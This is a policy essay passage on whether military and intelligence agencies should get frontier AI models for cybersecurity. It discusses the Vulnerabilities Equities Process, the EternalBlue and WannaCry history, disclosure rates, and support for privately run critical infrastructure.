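Military systems need protection as much as civilian ones do, and a failure in them could be worse. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to a US official, the model found vulnerabilities during a red-team exercise, in which testers attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. A policy that kept frontier models off classified networks would have left those flaws for a foreign spy with a similar model to find. It would also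 protect the public poorly, since a war or a loss of control over weapons is a catastrophe for civilians too.

Skill in attack also improves defence. A person who has broken into many networks knows which flaws matter, which alarms an intruder can avoid and which passwords administrators tend to reuse. The AI Security Institute's cloud exercise supports this, since attacking the platform gave clearer results than reading its source code.

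Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, says in Defence One that when analysts find a new flaw in an adversary's network, American systems may contain the same flaw, and the government then has to defend against it. Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA* reports a related argument from a source close to Anthropic, who said that the United States has to develop offensive capabilities to strengthen its defence because adversaries may be building similar tools.

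Intelligence agencies also have people and information that civilian defenders lack. CISA is short of staff, while the NSA has long employed specialists in finding software flaws. The NSA can also see attackers preparing abroad, which a utility can't see in its own logs. If a government has only a few months of lead time, it might reasonably give the tool first to the agency that can use it best.

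Governments can also sometimes stop attackers at the source. In February 2024 police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency took over the servers of LockBit, one of the largest ransomware gangs, and obtained keys that helped victims recover their files. The gang tried to resume within days, but it had lost much of its credibility with other criminals. A model that helped investigators get into such servers sooner could protect even hospitals that don't patch their software.

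Finally, the Pentagon's supporters can argue on democratic grounds that laws and elected officials should limit what a government may do, and that a company's terms of service are a poor substitute. A general who relies on a model also needs to know that the supplier will not change the model's refusals next month.

These arguments show that some military and intelligence staff need frontier models, but most of the arguments don't justify making the models generally available. Red-team testers attack systems with the owner's permission, so they can learn to attack without hacking a foreign government. The LockBit case involved police who had legal authority to act against one particular gang. The need for staff is partly a result of policy, because a government that cuts its civilian defence agency and gives the work to its intelligence agencies could have funded the civilian agency instead.

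Warning of attacks is the hardest use of AI to limit to a narrow deployment. Analysts often don't know which intercepted messages will reveal an attack, so they may need to search broadly. In that case, it is more practical to limit the purpose of a search and what analysts may do with unrelated messages than to limit the data the model reads.

A person can accept the democratic argument about who sets the limits without wanting fewer limits. A legislature could adopt Anthropic's two exclusions as law, or go further and restrict certain models to defence. Until it does, "any lawful purpose" allows whatever existing law does not prohibit, and much of that law was written before AI systems could read millions of messages.

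### When an agency wants to keep a flaw

Broad deployment also poses a problem when the same agency both attacks and defends. Suppose the NSA uses a frontier model to find a serious flaw in a router that American water companies and a foreign army both use. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the water companies get a patch, but the agency loses a way into the army's network. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can spy on the army, but criminals and foreign states can still find the flaw and use it against the water companies.

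The United States settles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the competing interests that agencies have in a flaw. The government published the process's charter in November 2017, and it works roughly as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat informs the other agencies on a review board. They include the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury and State as well as the CIA and the Pentagon.
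3. The agencies discuss how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could cause and how much intelligence it could yield.
4. The board tries to agree and votes if it can't. An agency that objects can take the matter to the National Security Council.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency normally tells the manufacturer within seven working days. If it chooses to keep the flaw, it reviews the decision every year.

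The process gives civilian departments a say in whether to disclose a flaw. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel point out in *After the Flood* (2026) that even the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous. But agreements with foreign partners or contractors can keep a flaw out of the process, and the public learns little about individual decisions.

The best-known case cited in favour of more disclosure is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers across a network. It let an attacker take over an unpatched computer without a password. The NSA used it for more than five years, according to press reports based on interviews with former officials. The Shadow Brokers then obtained it. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the group published the exploit a month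 later.

On 12 May, attackers whom the United States and Britain later linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers and locked users' files. It reached about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, Russian military hackers used the same exploit, along with other methods, in an attack on Ukraine called NotPetya. It spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to the White House. A tool that a government had kept for its own security contributed to one of the largest failures of civilian computer systems so far.

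EternalBlue does not prove that the NSA should disclose every flaw. The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry began, and organisations that had installed it were protected from infection through this flaw. The disaster therefore required slow patching as well as the theft. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, far more computers would probably have been patched by the time WannaCry began. But the agency would have given up whatever intelligence the exploit produced over those years, and outsiders can't estimate what that intelligence was worth.

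Defenders of the process reply that the government discloses most of the flaws it finds. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Manufacturers had fixed some of the rest before the agency could report them. The government's first public count under the later process listed 39 flaws disclosed in 2023, ten of which the board had considered in earlier years. The count did not include the number of flaws the government still held.

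A high disclosure rate is only partly reassuring, because it counts every flaw equally. An agency could disclose a hundred minor flaws and keep one as serious as EternalBlue. A constant rate also becomes less safe as the number of discoveries grows. An agency that finds 100 flaws a year and discloses 91% of them keeps nine. If a frontier model raises the total to 1,000, the agency keeps 90 at the same rate.

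As a rough estimate, at the rediscovery rates of 5.7% to 12.7% measured in 2017, other people would find about one of the nine unreported flaws at most, but between five and eleven of the 90. Defenders would receive 910 reports instead of 91, a large gain if the manufacturers had time to use them. If the rate rises to 50% because similar models tend to find the same flaws, other people would find 45 of the 90.

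The same change makes a secret flaw less useful to an intelligence agency, because a manufacturer with its own model may find and patch the flaw before the agency has used it much. AI therefore weakens the argument for keeping any particular flaw secret, except perhaps for a short operation. Healey and Daniel argue that the coming surge in vulnerabilities requires changes to the review process, in which people from many departments have so far discussed flaws one by one. A board that could discuss nine difficult cases carefully may not be able to do the same for hundreds.

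A government could avoid part of the conflict by requiring agencies to report every flaw they find with access granted for defence to the affected product's manufacturer. Flaws found in offensive work would still go through the board. The rule would need separate accounts and an outside inspector, because an analyst who saw a valuable flaw on the defensive side could tell a colleague on the offensive side.

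The NSA has tried different degrees of separation between spying and defence. In 2016 it merged its spying and defensive branches to share expertise. In 2019 it created a Cybersecurity Directorate to give defence a clearer identity and closer ties with industry. The directorate stayed inside the agency, so some of the benefits of working together and some of the conflict of interest remained. Britain has a similar arrangement, and the NCSC takes part in its equities process.

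### Infrastructure that governments don't run

Private companies run most critical infrastructure in the United States, including most of the electricity supply and nearly all telecommunications. Giving a model to every military and intelligence agency would not let them patch a power company's computers. The agencies could warn the company or its software suppliers, which would still have to act.

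Private companies are also finding many of the vulnerabilities, and a power company gets the resulting patches whether or not the government has a frontier model. The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026 as it did* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 vulnerabilities in one summer update to Chrome, compared with 11 in an equivalent update the year before. Google's own staff and tools had reported 401 of the 433. Oracle's July update contained 1,449 fixes, up from 309.

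As of late July, the US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities showed no rise in the number that attackers were using, despite the surge in discoveries. Suppliers may have been repairing flaws before criminals reached them, or attacks may take longer to appear in the catalogue. The security company Recorded Future estimated that attackers now took an average of 24 hours to exploit a vulnerability, down from 72 hours in 2025, so companies have less time to act on a patch or a warning.

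An intelligence agency can still help private defenders directly. The NSA offers free services to companies with defence contracts, such as a filter that blocks connections to known malicious internet addresses. A model that sorted intelligence faster could keep that filter more up to date. The benefit depends more on how soon the agency declassifies and shares what its staff learn than on how many of them have the model.

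Small operators have less to gain from this unless someone works with them. Ee and Kraprayoon describe hospitals, utilities and port authorities that hold sensitive data or run vital systems but have underinvested in security for years. Criminals used to overlook many of them because skilled attackers were scarce, but AI is reducing that scarcity. An engineer with a good model and permission to change system settings, spending a month at a water company, would probably protect it more than another thousand licences at the Pentagon would.
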